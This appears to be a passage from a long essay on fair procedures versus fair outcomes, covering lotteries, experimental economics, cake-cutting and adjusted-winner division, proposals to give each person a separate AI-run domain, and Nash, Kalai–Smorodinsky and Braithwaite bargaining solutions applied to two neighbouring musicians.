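Someone who wants equal prospects will choose "winner takes all", where each person can expect 5. Someone who wants equal results will choose "shared luck", where the gap between Ada and Ben is always 2 instead of 10. Each can accuse the other of tolerating inequality, because Ben is always behind Ada in "shared luck" and somebody always ends up with nothing in "winner takes all".

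Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids this choice, because the expected total always equals the sum of what each person expects. With equal weights, both lotteries come to 10. People who also care about equality have to decide whether to measure it before or after the lottery.

Measuring equality after the coin has landed can also mean overruling a preference that everyone shares. If "shared luck" is replaced with a guaranteed 4 for each person, Ada and Ben would both rather have "winner takes all", which gives each of them 5 on average. Someone who cares enough about equal results would insist on the 4s. That person could reply that Ada and Ben agree only because neither knows who will lose, and that the loser, with 0, is bound to wish they had taken the 4.

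### Can fairness make everyone worse off?

Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, argue that anyone who gives fairness independent weight must, in some possible case, choose what is worse for everybody. This violates the Pareto principle, which favours any change that makes everyone better off. By "fairness" they mean principles based at least partly on something besides people's well-being, excluding principles about how equally well-being is spread. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to a preference for equal results, but it does apply to a preference for fair procedures if that preference doesn't depend on what the procedures do for anyone.

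Kaplow and Shavell's simpler argument concerns people who are all in the same position. If total well-being is higher under rule B than under rule A, each of them is better off under B, so choosing A because it is fairer makes everyone worse off. Suppose nobody in a town has kidney disease yet, and all residents are equally likely to need a kidney one day and equally likely to be the doctors' favourite. A public lottery that costs each resident a pound more than letting the doctors choose, without changing anyone's prospects, leaves every resident a pound worse off. Kaplow and Shavell think such cases matter especially to people who believe in the Golden Rule or in choosing principles from behind a veil of ignorance, because people applying these tests of impartiality imagine themselves in similar positions.

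The second argument covers people in different positions as well. It goes in three steps:

1. Imagine a fair system and an unfair one that leave every person equally well off. In Kaplow and Shavell's example, the fair system makes wrongdoers compensate their victims. In the unfair one, wrongdoers pay the same amount in fines, and social insurance looks after the victims. If fairness has any weight of its own, the fair system is better.
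2. Now let the unfair system save a little on administration, perhaps a penny per person, and share the savings equally.
3. A penny is too little to outweigh a serious unfairness, so the fair system is still better. But everyone is now a penny worse off under it.

The legal scholar Howard Chang objected that a principle of fairness could give way whenever following it would hurt everyone. Kaplow and Shavell reply that a gain of a billionth of a cent per person would then outweigh any amount of unfairness, which nobody who takes fairness seriously would accept. Their proof works even if a unit of cost counts for a trillion times as much as a unit of fairness, as long as there is some such limit. This seems a good answer to Chang, but it also gives their opponents an argument. If it is absurd for a billionth of a cent to outweigh a grave injustice, perhaps the Pareto principle is wrong, at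 least when the gains are that small.

Another reply is that people may value the procedure itself. If Ben minds when doctors pass him over for a friend, he is worse off for it, and a penny won't make up for that. Kaplow and Shavell can agree, because their wider work counts a taste for fair treatment as part of well-being. But then unfairness matters only as much as people mind it. The women in Yancy's example grew up believing that they deserved half portions, so the unfairness to them would not count. Anyone who thinks they are still treated unfairly has to give fairness the independent weight that Kaplow and Shavell reject, and accept that it will sometimes leave everyone a penny worse off.

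### Do people accept unequal results from a fair lottery?

Economists have used the ultimatum game to test how much people mind unfair procedures. One player proposes how to split some money, and a second player, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a responder who rejects one is willing to give up money to refuse the deal.

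Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, used a variant in which the proposer could choose a division favouring themselves, one favouring the responder, or a fair option. The fair option was an equal split in one version and an unbiased lottery between the two unequal divisions in another. Responders reacted to the division favouring the proposer in much the same way whether the proposer had passed over the equal split or the lottery. Bolton and colleagues conclude that an unbiased procedure is an acceptable substitute for an unbiased division.

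In that game, though, responders may have been punishing a greedy proposer. Sugden and Wang describe an earlier experiment by Sally Blount with the same difficulty, in which people accepted a bad offer more readily when an unbiased random device produced it than when another player chose it. In a second experiment by Bolton and colleagues, a computer drew every offer at random, so there was no greedy proposer to punish. Responders still accepted a lopsided result more readily when the draw was unbiased than when it strongly favoured the other player. The money on offer was the same, so they must have been reacting to the odds.

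Later experiments support a weaker version of the finding. Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2012), in *Everyone Wants a Chance*, report that other researchers repeated the original experiment with modified dictator games, in which one player decides and the other has no veto, and found that equal chances only partly replaced equal results. They also describe a study by Michał Krawczyk in which people in groups of four had different probabilities of winning prizes, and each proposed a tax to redistribute the winnings. Perhaps surprisingly, people didn't propose higher taxes when the probabilities were more unequal.

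Grimalda and colleagues used a lottery to assign the roles in an ultimatum game. The proposer has an advantage, usually keeping more than 60% of the money. In different versions of the game, the favoured player had a 50%, 80%, 99% or 100% chance of becoming the proposer. The more unequal the chances, the less often responders accepted a given offer. Raising the weaker player's chance from zero to 1% significantly increased acceptance, although a 1% chance of a somewhat better role is worth almost nothing in money. People also tolerated very unequal chances in a single round if the chances evened out over the 20 rounds. In the published version of the paper, Grimalda and colleagues add that they were surprised to find that fully equal chances did not give the most efficient results.

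Sugden and Wang tested whether the same holds when an unequal result comes from competition instead of a lottery. Two players drew cards, the higher card won, and under the unfair rules one player could replace their card more often than the other. The winner got nine lottery tickets and the loser three. The players could then take tickets from each other, destroying two of every three they took. They took more after unfair rules than after fair ones, and even the players whom the unfair rules had helped did so.

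Chlaß (2026), in *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions*, argues that the experiment is confounded. Extra replacement cards raise a player's chance of winning, so people may have been reacting to unequal expected winnings rather than to unequal opportunities as such. The taking game is also lopsided, since the loser moves first and usually has more options. The first criticism matters less here, because someone who cares about equality ex ante would object to unequal expected winnings. The second makes the taking a less reliable measure of anger about the card game. Bolton and colleagues' experiment with the computer is cleaner evidence, though it concerns small sums of money rather than kidneys.

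### Drawing lots for the whole decision

A group can also draw lots to choose who decides. Under random dictatorship, everyone names their favourite option, and the favourite of one randomly drawn person wins. With n people and an even draw, each has a 1/n chance of getting exactly what they want.

Random dictatorship gives nobody a reason to lie, because a person's ballot matters only if the lot falls on them, and then they get whatever they wrote down. Xannon's averaging can reward lying. If the others propose thirds and Zaire wants exactly half the pie, he has to claim 5/6 of it, since (1/3 + 1/3 + 5/6) ÷ 3 = 1/2. In 1977, the philosopher Allan Gibbard studied methods that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a choice, possibly with the help of chance. He proved that if such a method never rewards lying, and never picks an option when everyone prefers some other one, it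 must be a random dictatorship. The draw could still favour some people, but if the method has to treat everyone alike, each of the n people has a 1/n chance of being drawn.

The argument for tossing a coin for the kidney does not carry over to a draw for the whole decision. Ada and Ben each have a claim to the kidney, and the toss gives each of them a chance of getting it. It is much less clear that anyone has a claim to decide everything for everybody else, so it is unclear what claim a chance of doing so would satisfy. The stakes also differ, because Ben stays on the waiting list with everything he had before if he loses the toss, while someone who loses the draw for the whole decision may lose anything the winner wants to take.

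Random dictatorship also ignores compromises, which isn't a problem with a single kidney because no compromise is possible. Suppose half of a group of 100 people prefer plan A and the other half prefer plan B. Each person values their favourite at 10, the other group's favourite at 0, and plan C at 9. The draw never picks C, because C is nobody's favourite. It gives each person an average of 5, so all 100 people would rather have C than the draw. They could agree on C in advance, and some bargaining proposals use random dictatorship only as the disagreement point, meaning what people get if they fail to agree.

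Holding a separate draw for each of many decisions would help a little, because most people would win some of the time. The players in Grimalda and colleagues' experiment accepted very unequal rounds on that basis. A single draw that settles everything gives the losers no later chance to win.

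## Cutting a cake and dividing the future

A cake, unlike a kidney, can be divided between people who want different parts of it. Rawls's cake example leaves out such differences, because everyone in it accepts equal slices as the right result. If one child prefers chocolate and the other vanilla, and a parent gives each of them half of each flavour, both would be happier trading for their favourite. Researchers in fair division look for procedures that respond to what each person likes. They consider a procedure fair if it provably leads to a fair result.

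### Who should hold the knife?

Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Ann values only the chocolate, and Bob values both flavours equally. One of them cuts the cake into two pieces, and the other chooses a piece.

If Ann cuts without knowing Bob's tastes, she can be sure of getting half the chocolate only by putting half of it in each piece. She values only the chocolate, so she doesn't care where the vanilla goes. Bob gets half the cake if she splits the vanilla evenly, and three quarters if she leaves it all in one piece, which he then takes.

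If Ann knows Bob's tastes, she can do much better. She puts all the vanilla and 1% of the chocolate in one piece, and the rest of the chocolate in the other. Bob takes the piece with the vanilla, which is 50.5% of the cake, and Ann gets 99% of what she values. This is a gamble, since Bob could take the chocolate out of spite, giving up 1% of the cake to make her lose nearly everything she values.

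If Bob cuts and knows Ann's tastes, he makes one piece out of 51% of the chocolate and nothing else. Ann takes it, and Bob keeps the remaining 74.5% of the cake.

| Who cuts | Ann's share, as she values it | Bob's share, as he values it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, not knowing Bob's tastes | 50% | 50% to 75% |
| Ann, knowing Bob's tastes | 99% | 50.5% |
| Bob, knowing Ann's tastes | 51% | 74.5% |

All these divisions are proportional, meaning that each of n people gets at least 1/n of the whole by their own valuation. They are also envy-free, meaning that nobody prefers another person's share to their own. For two people the conditions are equivalent, because anyone who thinks they have less than half must think the other person has more. With three people, a division can be proportional without being envy-free, because someone may have exactly a third by their own valuation and still envy a neighbour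 who seems to them to have half.

Cut-and-choose guarantees each person at least half the cake, by their own valuation, if they play safe, but it does not determine who gets more than half. The University of Northern Iowa's *Two person fair division* calls the method unfair for this reason. The chooser has the advantage when neither person knows the other's tastes, and the cutter has it when the cutter knows the chooser's tastes. Ann and Bob could toss a coin to decide who cuts, which would give them equal chances at each role but would not make their shares equally satisfying.

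A division is equitable if each person values their own share as highly as the other person values theirs. It is efficient if no other division would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Brams, Jones and Klamler (2007) point out in *Better Ways to Cut a Cake* that a cautious cutter who knows nothing about the chooser gets exactly half, while the chooser usually gets more, so cut-and-choose is not equitable. It can also be inefficient. If Ann cuts two identical pieces, she ends up with vanilla that she doesn't value and Bob would gladly have. Brams and colleagues call the method efficient, but they compare it only with other divisions that a single straight cut could make.

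The only division of this cake that is both equitable and efficient gives Ann two thirds of the chocolate and Bob the rest of the cake, which is two thirds of the whole. A cutter who knows the other person's tastes has no reason to offer this division.

Whether Ann and Bob should aim for equal satisfaction is a separate question. Two thirds each is equal only as a percentage. If Ann is starving and Bob has just had lunch, the cake is worth more to Ann. The Nash bargaining solution here picks the division with the largest product of the two percentages. It would give Ann all the chocolate and Bob all the vanilla, since 100% × 50% is more than 67% × 67%.

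With three people, making everyone equally satisfied can also conflict with avoiding envy. Brams and colleagues imagine a cake where two people prefer the ends, one more strongly than the other, and a third likes every part equally. If the cake is cut only twice, an envy-free division has to give the first two people end pieces of the same length, because otherwise the one with the shorter piece would envy the other. But the person with the stronger preference then values her piece more than the other values theirs, so the two aren't equally satisfied.

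### Dividing several goods at once

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor invented adjusted winner, a method for two people to divide several goods or settle several issues. NYU's *Adjusted Winner* illustrates it with a hypothetical divorce from a manual for lawyers. The husband and wife each distribute 100 points across the issues without seeing the other's points.

| Issue | Husband | Wife |
|---|---|---|
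| Sole custody of their son | 25 | 65 |
| Alimony | 60 | 25 |
| House | 15 | 10 |

1. Each issue goes to whoever put more points on it. The wife gets custody, worth 65 points to her. The husband gets his way on alimony and receives the house, for a total of 75.
2. The husband is ahead, so he has to give something back. Every point his wife gains from the house costs him 15/10 = 1.5 points, while every point she gains on alimony would cost him 60/25 = 2.4. He therefore starts with the house.
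3. Giving her the whole house would put her ahead, so they share it. If he keeps a fraction p, their totals are equal when 60 + 15p = 65 + 10(1 − p), which gives p = 3/5. Each of them ends up with 69 points.

The couple never has to split more than one item. Brams and Taylor proved that the result is envy-free, equitable and efficient, judged by the points the two people announce. Pacuit, Parikh and Salame give a short proof in *Some Results on Adjusted Winner* that each person gets at least 50 points. Suppose both got fewer than 50. The husband put at least as many points as his wife on everything he keeps, so she would also value his share at fewer than 50 points. She would then value the two shares together at fewer than 100 points, which is impossible because she assigned exactly 100.

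Pacuit and colleagues also show that both people get exactly 50 only when their points are identical, and that both do better the more their priorities differ. People who disagree about what matters most are therefore easier to satisfy together, provided they are dividing things each can enjoy separately.

Adding up points makes sense only if the issues are separable, meaning that winning one does not change what another is worth. The divorce may not meet this condition, since a parent with sole custody probably has more use for the house. The method also assumes that half of a good is worth half as much as all of it. Pacuit and colleagues mention flatmates, who share a kitchen but each get much more than half the benefit of having one.

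### What happens when people lie

People may not announce their points honestly. In an example from NYU, a couple is dividing a Matisse and a Picasso. The wife values the Matisse at 75 points and the Picasso at 25, and the husband values them the other way round. If both are honest, each gets their favourite, worth 75 points to them.

Now suppose the wife knows her husband's points and announces 26 for the Matisse and 74 for the Picasso. She still wins the Matisse by one point but seems far behind, with 26 points to his 75. To make the totals equal, he has to give her about a third of the Picasso. By their true valuations, she ends up with about 83 points and he ends up with just over 50.

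If the husband tries the same trick at the same time, he announces 74 for the Matisse and 26 for the Picasso. Each then wins the painting they like less, and each gets 25 points instead of 75. Someone who announces their true points is sure of at least 50, whatever the other person does, but someone who lies can get less.

If Ann and Bob are both honest, the adjusted winner method gives each of them a share they value at two thirds of the whole cake. But if Ann knows that Bob will put 50 points on each flavour, she can put 51 on chocolate and 49 on vanilla. She then gets about 99% of the chocolate, the same as when she cut the cake knowing his tastes. The method removes the cutter's advantage only if people are honest or know little about each other.

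NYU considers lying a minor problem in practice, because few people know the other side's points exactly. When both sides do know, it is hard to predict what points they will announce. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) found in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* that sometimes, whatever the two people announce, at least one of them could gain by announcing something different. However, there is always a pair of announcements that leaves neither person able to gain more than a tiny amount by changing theirs.

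Brams and colleagues prove that any procedure that makes a single cut where both people are equally satisfied rewards some lies, even when the people know nothing about each other's tastes. Their alternative, the surplus procedure, first gives each person a piece they value at half the cake. It then usually divides the rest so that each person gets the same proportion of the value they place on it. Ann would get 75% of what she values and Bob 62.5%. This is less equal than two thirds each, but people who want the best share they can be sure of have no reason to lie.

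### A separate universe for everyone

People who disagree about an AI's values might also divide the future. Each person would get a share of the future's resources, and an AI would run that share according to that person's values. In the earlier example, half of a group of 100 people preferred plan A, half preferred plan B, and drawing lots gave each person an average of 5 out of 10. If they carry out both plans at half size, and half a plan is worth half as much as a whole one, everyone gets 5 for certain. If half a plan is worth three quarters as much, everyone gets 7.5.

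The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, makes a proposal of this kind. He thinks merging incompatible values is the hardest part of aligning an AI with many people, and would avoid it by giving each person a simulated universe that a superintelligent AI adapts to their wishes. A person could choose to live in danger, for example, or to rule as a king. People could visit one another, or live together if they agreed on a set of values, but they would need to be free to leave. Yampolskiy assumes that AI will be able to learn each person's values accurately, which would give people less opportunity to lie about them.

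*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) describes a similar future. ELYSIUM stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". An AI advocate would act on each person's extrapolated volition and build them a utopia. People would control non-overlapping places, but universal rules would forbid unwanted torture, using a utopia as a weapon, and creating minds that do not welcome being created.

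Roko thinks separation would prevent most conflict, because people mostly quarrel with those near them, and very isolated people need little policing. Roko expects that people would then negotiate mostly over resources, which would be easier than negotiating over values. It is plausible that separation would prevent burglary and disputes with noisy neighbours, but less plausible that it would prevent moral conflicts, since people have campaigned against slavery and whaling in countries they never visited.

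### Caring about other people's shares

Suppose 100 people receive domains of equal size, and 60 of them use theirs for bullfights. Bob, one of the 100, cares about bulls wherever they are. He has his full share of the resources, and he wouldn't want to swap, since he could do no more with anyone else's domain. But he controls only 1% of the places where a bull might suffer. Proportional and envy-free division was enough for the cake because neither Ann nor Bob minded what the other did with their piece.

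A general rule against bullfighting would satisfy Bob but not the 60 people who enjoy it. Adopting the rule would also require all hundred people to make a decision about values together, which separate domains were supposed to make unnecessary.

Yampolskiy says his plan is better for everybody except those who want other people to have less suitable universes. This exception is broader than it may seem, because it includes people like Bob, who has nothing against bullfighting enthusiasts but can't protect the bulls without frustrating those enthusiasts.

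It would help if the bulls were not conscious, and Yampolskiy allows for universes whose other inhabitants only seem to have minds. But many people would want real company. Roko expects most people to fill their utopias with others and put themselves at the top, and sees no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable treatment of those who consent to lower status. Roko tentatively suggests requiring informed consent, and perhaps limiting how much of a created person's life may be miserable.

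Roko also expects people to haggle over what rights they have in one another's utopias, and admits to having no fully satisfactory solution. One suggestion is to let people block an activity by giving up as many resources as it uses. Both sides would lose those resources, so they would have a strong reason to negotiate. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of the proposal, replied that this would be a very small sacrifice for people who want little for themselves. Ten people who are each content with a tenth of their share could together give up enough to shut down nine others completely. He also warned that anyone who wants to harm others will have a clever AI advocate looking for ways around the rules.

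People who care about one another's domains may also have reasons to cooperate. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with a common good that everyone values. Suppose each person gets 1,000 units of value from filling their own galaxy with simulations of themselves, and 1 unit from every galaxy, including other people's, that contains the common good. Acting alone, each person chooses simulations and gets 1,000 units, but if they all choose the common good, each gets 1,000,000.

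Separate domains are inefficient in that case, just as it was inefficient for Ann to hold vanilla she didn't want. A voluntary agreement could fix this, but each person would gain 999 units by staying out while the others kept to it. Forethought, a research organisation, tentatively favours spreading power widely and finding better ways to coordinate. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes trade or compromise between people who partly agree about ethics as the most likely route to a very good future.

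### Starting together or starting apart

People with separate domains would still need some common rules, so somebody has to set those rules and decide whether anyone can change them. Yudkowsky discussed this in 2004 when considering whether an AI should follow each person's volition separately instead of humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. He thought separate volitions might be a good final arrangement but a bad initial dynamic, his term for the first procedure the programmers install, whose output may later replace it.

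He argues that a collective can decide to give everyone a separate domain, but people who start in separate domains have no way to decide together to replace the system. He calls this "a one-way hatch". Any mistake the programmers make about who counts as an individual, or about how the domains may affect one another, will last forever.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a six-month-old baby, whose parents expect it to grow into a human adult, though the baby's own mind contains no such plan. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's volition might turn it into a strange super-infant, and its parents would have no say. Yudkowsky has similar doubts about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what most people would call a rescue. He leaves open whether babies should grow up in the usual way. A collective could still decide to let babies follow their own volitions, but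 starting from individual volitions would settle the question before anyone had considered it.

The same text includes an exchange with a reader, Christian Rovner, who worried that a majority of extrapolated volitions could override people's rights. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want to give a small minority's idea of an inalienable right power over him. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves." He decided he must be a libertarian, and said libertarianism is about not imposing your volition on others.

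Yudkowsky replied that Rovner should go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Programmers who install separate domains make that choice for everyone, including people who would rather live under common rules. Rovner said he thought he understood but still felt uncomfortable.

His discomfort seems reasonable. A domain lets each adult rule only themselves, whereas a collective can force people to do things. Yudkowsky concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to build an AI that allows such coercion. He also says he would start with individuals if that were the choice people could later undo, so his case depends on reversibility, not on the majority being right.

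Neither choice is as easy or as hard to undo as this suggests. A collective can create separate domains only if it wants to, and Yudkowsky admits that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, who could then do nothing about it. Programmers who start with separate domains could let the domains' owners vote to change the common rules. If the vote had to be unanimous, as in Barberà and Jackson's rule for amending a constitution, any one of billions of people could block a change. If less than unanimity were enough, a majority could overrule people who had relied on their domains for protection, which is the coercion Rovner feared.

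Roko suggests that ELYSIUM could also begin collectively, with humans using AI to help negotiate its common rules before anyone's utopia starts. Yudkowsky recommends this order. Before negotiating, they would have to know what each person gets if the negotiations fail.

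## Two musicians who disturb each other: fairness as a bargain

People who can manage well without an agreement can usually hold out for a better one. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, worked out what this means for two bachelors in adjoining flats. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. Each disturbs the other, so they have to decide who plays on which evenings. Braithwaite, a philosopher at Cambridge, looked for advice that was fair to both using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

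The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) lists how much each man values the four possible outcomes of an evening.

| What happens | Luke (piano) | Matthew (trumpet) |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |

The numbers describe each man's preferences between gambles. Luke's 1/2 means that he is indifferent between an evening of Matthew's trumpet and an even chance of playing alone or of both playing at once. Each scale runs from that man's worst evening to his best, so Luke's 1 and Matthew's 1 need not represent the same amount of happiness.

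If they can't agree, both will play every evening, which gives Luke 0 and Matthew 1/9. Taking turns is better for both. If Luke plays on a fraction z of the evenings and Matthew on the rest, Luke averages 1/2 + z/2 and Matthew averages 1 − 7z/9, so Luke gets at least 1/2 and Matthew at least 2/9, whatever z is. However, they want different values of z.

Braithwaite would give Luke 17 of every 43 evenings and Matthew the other 26. *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (Vanderschraaf 2018) reports the split as 16 and 27, but Braithwaite's method applied to these payoffs gives 17 and 26, which are also the figures in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*.

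Matthew gets more evenings mainly because he minds the noise less. Both playing at once is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew prefers it to silence. Luke therefore loses more if the talks fail, and Matthew can use this to press for better terms. Game theorists call this a threat advantage.

### Two rules for choosing an agreement

A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties could reach by agreement, including by taking turns or drawing lots. The disagreement point is the utility each party gets if they don't agree. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one combination from the feasible set, given the disagreement point.

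The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known rule in 1950. He started from four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: no other feasible agreement is better for one party and worse for nobody.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
- Scale invariance: measuring one party's utility on a different scale does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements that the rule did not pick does not change its choice.

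Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. It picks the agreement with the largest product of gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point.

The proof starts by rescaling utilities, which scale invariance allows, so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible agreement can then have utilities adding up to more than 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a larger product. In a bigger problem where every pair of utilities adding up to 2 or less is feasible, an efficient and symmetrical rule must pick (1, 1), because the problem is symmetrical. Removing the extra agreements brings back the original problem, and by the last axiom the choice is still (1, 1).

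Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. Each party receives the same fraction of its maximum gain, and that fraction is as large as possible. A party's maximum gain is the most it could gain from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than having no agreement.

The two rules can differ considerably. Suppose the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1/2) and (0, 1), and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The efficient agreements lie on the line from (0, 1) to (1, 1/2), where the second person gets 1 minus half of what the first person gets. The product of the gains is u₁(1 − u₁/2), which rises until u₁ = 1, so Nash's rule picks (1, 1/2). Each person could gain at most 1, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives them equal amounts, and solving u = 1 − u/2 gives (2/3, 2/3).

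Nash's rule gives the first person the most they could hope for and the second person half of the most they could hope for. Scale invariance makes it meaningless to compare the two people's utilities, so the rule's defenders can't justify this result by saying that moving from (2/3, 2/3) to (1, 1/2) gives the first person an extra 1/3 and takes only 1/6 from the second. Nash's rule compares only percentage changes, and this move raises the first person's gain by 50% and lowers the second person's by 25%.

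Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth axiom with individual monotonicity, which says that nobody should lose when the parties have more to share and the most each could gain stays the same. Suppose the efficient agreements in the last example had run from (0, 1) to (2/3, 2/3) and then down to (1, 0). That problem is symmetrical, so both rules pick (2/3, 2/3). If (1, 1/2) then becomes possible, Nash's rule picks it instead, and the second person drops from 2/3 to 1/2 because there is more to share.

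The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is awkward in its own way, because removing options that nobody was going to use can leave a person worse off. Suppose someone removes every agreement that gives the first person more than 2/3. The agreement (2/3, 2/3) is still available, but the first person's maximum has fallen, so the rule now picks (1/2, 3/4) instead.

No known rule avoids every objection of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the choice among bargaining solutions to the choice among voting rules, where Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect answer. Braithwaite's rule, which gives the parties equal gains in a common unit, has neither of these faults, but it works only if there is such a unit.

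### Braithwaite's unit

Braithwaite took his common unit from the structure of the game, as Patrick Suppes's *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1958) explains. Each musician has a cautious strategy that maximizes the payoff he is guaranteed, and another that minimizes the best result his neighbour can get. Braithwaite assumed that each musician would gain equally by switching from the first strategy to the second while the other stayed cautious. With these payoffs, 6 units on Luke's scale count as much as 5 on Matthew's. Under the 17 and 26 split, Luke gains 30/43 and Matthew gains 25/43 on their own scales, and these gains are equal in the common unit.

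Suppes admired Braithwaite's attempt but was sceptical of his unit. Braithwaite had defended it with arguments about the geometry of a parabola, and Suppes doubted that these would persuade two quarrelling musicians to give up evenings. Howard Raiffa had earlier proposed equal gains without a special unit, treating the distance from each person's worst outcome to their best as the same for both.

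The table applies all four rules to the musicians. In the last column, neither man plays if they can't agree, perhaps because the landlord has banned music until they do.

| Rule | Luke's share if both play without an agreement | Luke's share if both stay silent without one |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/14 (7%) | 13/42 (31%) |
| Raiffa | 7/23 (30%) | 12/23 (52%) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4/11 (36%) | 27/62 (44%) |
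| Braithwaite | 17/43 (40%) | 26/43 (60%) |

Every rule favours Matthew if failure to agree means noise. Changing that outcome to silence gives Luke more under every rule, and under Braithwaite's rule the two men exactly swap shares. The landlord's ban has this effect even though nobody expects to sit in silence and neither man has become more deserving, more musical or more fond of playing.

The disagreement point explains only part of the result. Nash's rule favours Matthew in both columns because Luke quite enjoys the trumpet when he isn't playing himself, while Matthew gets little from the piano. Giving an evening to Matthew therefore moves Luke down only half of his scale and moves Matthew up most of his.

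### Starting points and threats

The disagreement point affects how Nash's rule divides 10 units between two parties who value every unit equally. If both would get nothing without an agreement, each gets 5. If the first party would get 4 without an agreement and the second nothing, agreeing gains them 6 units in total. The rule splits that gain equally, so the first party ends up with 7 units and the second with 3.

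This gives people a reason to make disagreement worse for each other. Suppose both parties would have 4 units without an agreement, so that they would again settle on 5 each. The first party then finds a way to destroy the other's 4 units by giving up 1 of its own. If everyone believes the threat, the disagreement point becomes (3, 0) and the parties settle on (6.5, 3.5). The first party gains 1.5 units without having to carry out the threat. Nash extended his theory in 1953 to cover bargainers who choose their threats before they negotiate.

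Anyone who proposes a bargain over an AI's values has to say what happens if the parties cannot agree. A parliament of delegates, for instance, needs a fallback. If the fallback is that the developer does as it likes, the developer starts with most of the units.

### Axioms or alternating offers?

Nash's axioms describe the agreement but not how the parties reach it, so his solution looks like a standard of outcome fairness. But it can also be derived from a procedure. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein studied two people who take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. If one rejects a proposal, that person makes the next one after a delay, which makes the money worth less to both.

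Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of the money by 10%. The proposer must offer the responder at least 90% of what the responder could get by proposing next, and has no reason to offer more. If a proposer keeps x out of 10, the responder gets 10 − x = 0.9x, so x is about 5.26. If each round reduces the value by only 1%, the proposer keeps about 5.03. The advantage of going first disappears as the rounds get shorter, and the division approaches Nash's (5, 5).

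In 1986, Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky connected this procedure to Nash's solution more generally. In one of their models, the bargainers are patient, but each rejection carries a small risk that the talks will break down. In the example where a breakdown leaves the first party with 4 and the second with nothing, a 10% risk gives the first party about 7.16 when it makes the first offer and 6.84 when the other side does. With a 1% risk, both amounts are within 0.02 of 7. So when the risk is small, two rational people making offers in turn would agree on almost exactly the (7, 3) split that Nash's axioms select.

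The comparison also helps identify the right disagreement point. Suppose delay is costly but the talks can't break down by accident, and the first party has an offer elsewhere worth 4. Staying brings 5, so the threat to leave is not credible and the result remains (5, 5). An outside offer of 6 would raise the first party's share to 6, not to the 8 that Nash's formula gives with a disagreement point of (6, 0).

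The rules of negotiation also affect who gets what. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* points out that if one party can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can claim almost the whole gain. The entry still describes an axiomatic solution as implausible if no process of negotiation would lead to it. When the parties can trade offers, the more patient one gets more. If each round of delay reduces the value of the money by 1% for one party and 2% for the other, the first gets about two thirds of it. It is hard to see why patience, which often comes from being richer, should entitle anyone to more.

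With three or more people, the procedure no longer leads to a single division. Vanderschraaf cites Avner Shaked's example, in which three people take turns making offers and any efficient division can result. He suggests that people learn a solution from repeated experience, as they learn which side of the road to drive on. In his computer simulations, learners could settle on various conventions. He concludes that equal shares and equal gains stand out, and that equal gains tend to prevail when the two differ. This may explain why people find equal gains natural, but they can also learn an unfair convention, as they did in Yancy's imagined society of half portions.

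Calling the bargain "procedural" therefore doesn't show that it is fair. Rawls's gamblers each began with $25. If one of them had stolen that money, their fair bets would not have justified the result.

### Should threats count?

Rawls used the musicians to argue against deriving justice from bargaining. In *A Theory of Justice*, he notes that Matthew gets more evenings because of his threat advantage, then replaces the trumpeter with a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays at the same time. The drummer already has his best outcome without an agreement, so on Braithwaite's analysis it would be fair for him to drum whenever he liked. Rawls thinks the analysis has clearly gone wrong because it lacks a morally acceptable starting point.

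Rawls generalizes the objection in his later book *Justice as Fairness*. In a passage quoted in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025), he says that a fair agreement between free and equal people must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. He mocks the alternative as the maxim "To persons according to their threat advantage". His remedy is to have people choose principles without knowing what advantages they have.

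The political philosopher Brian Barry opens *Theories of Justice* with the same case, under the heading "Don't shoot the trumpeter!". He distinguishes two ideas of justice that writers often treat as one. If justice is mutual advantage, fair terms are those that self-interested people would accept given what each could get without an agreement. Justice as impartiality instead requires terms that people could accept whatever their position, without relying on their power. In the words of Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 127*, Barry denied that justice could be merely a "compromise between egoists".

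Mutual advantage alone does not favour 26 evenings over 21 or 22. If the musicians played equally often, Luke would average 0.75 and Matthew about 0.61, which is far better for both than playing at once. Equal time is also efficient, since neither man could do better without the other doing worse. The only argument against it is that the agreement should reflect how well each man would do without one, which Barry would call a measure of power.

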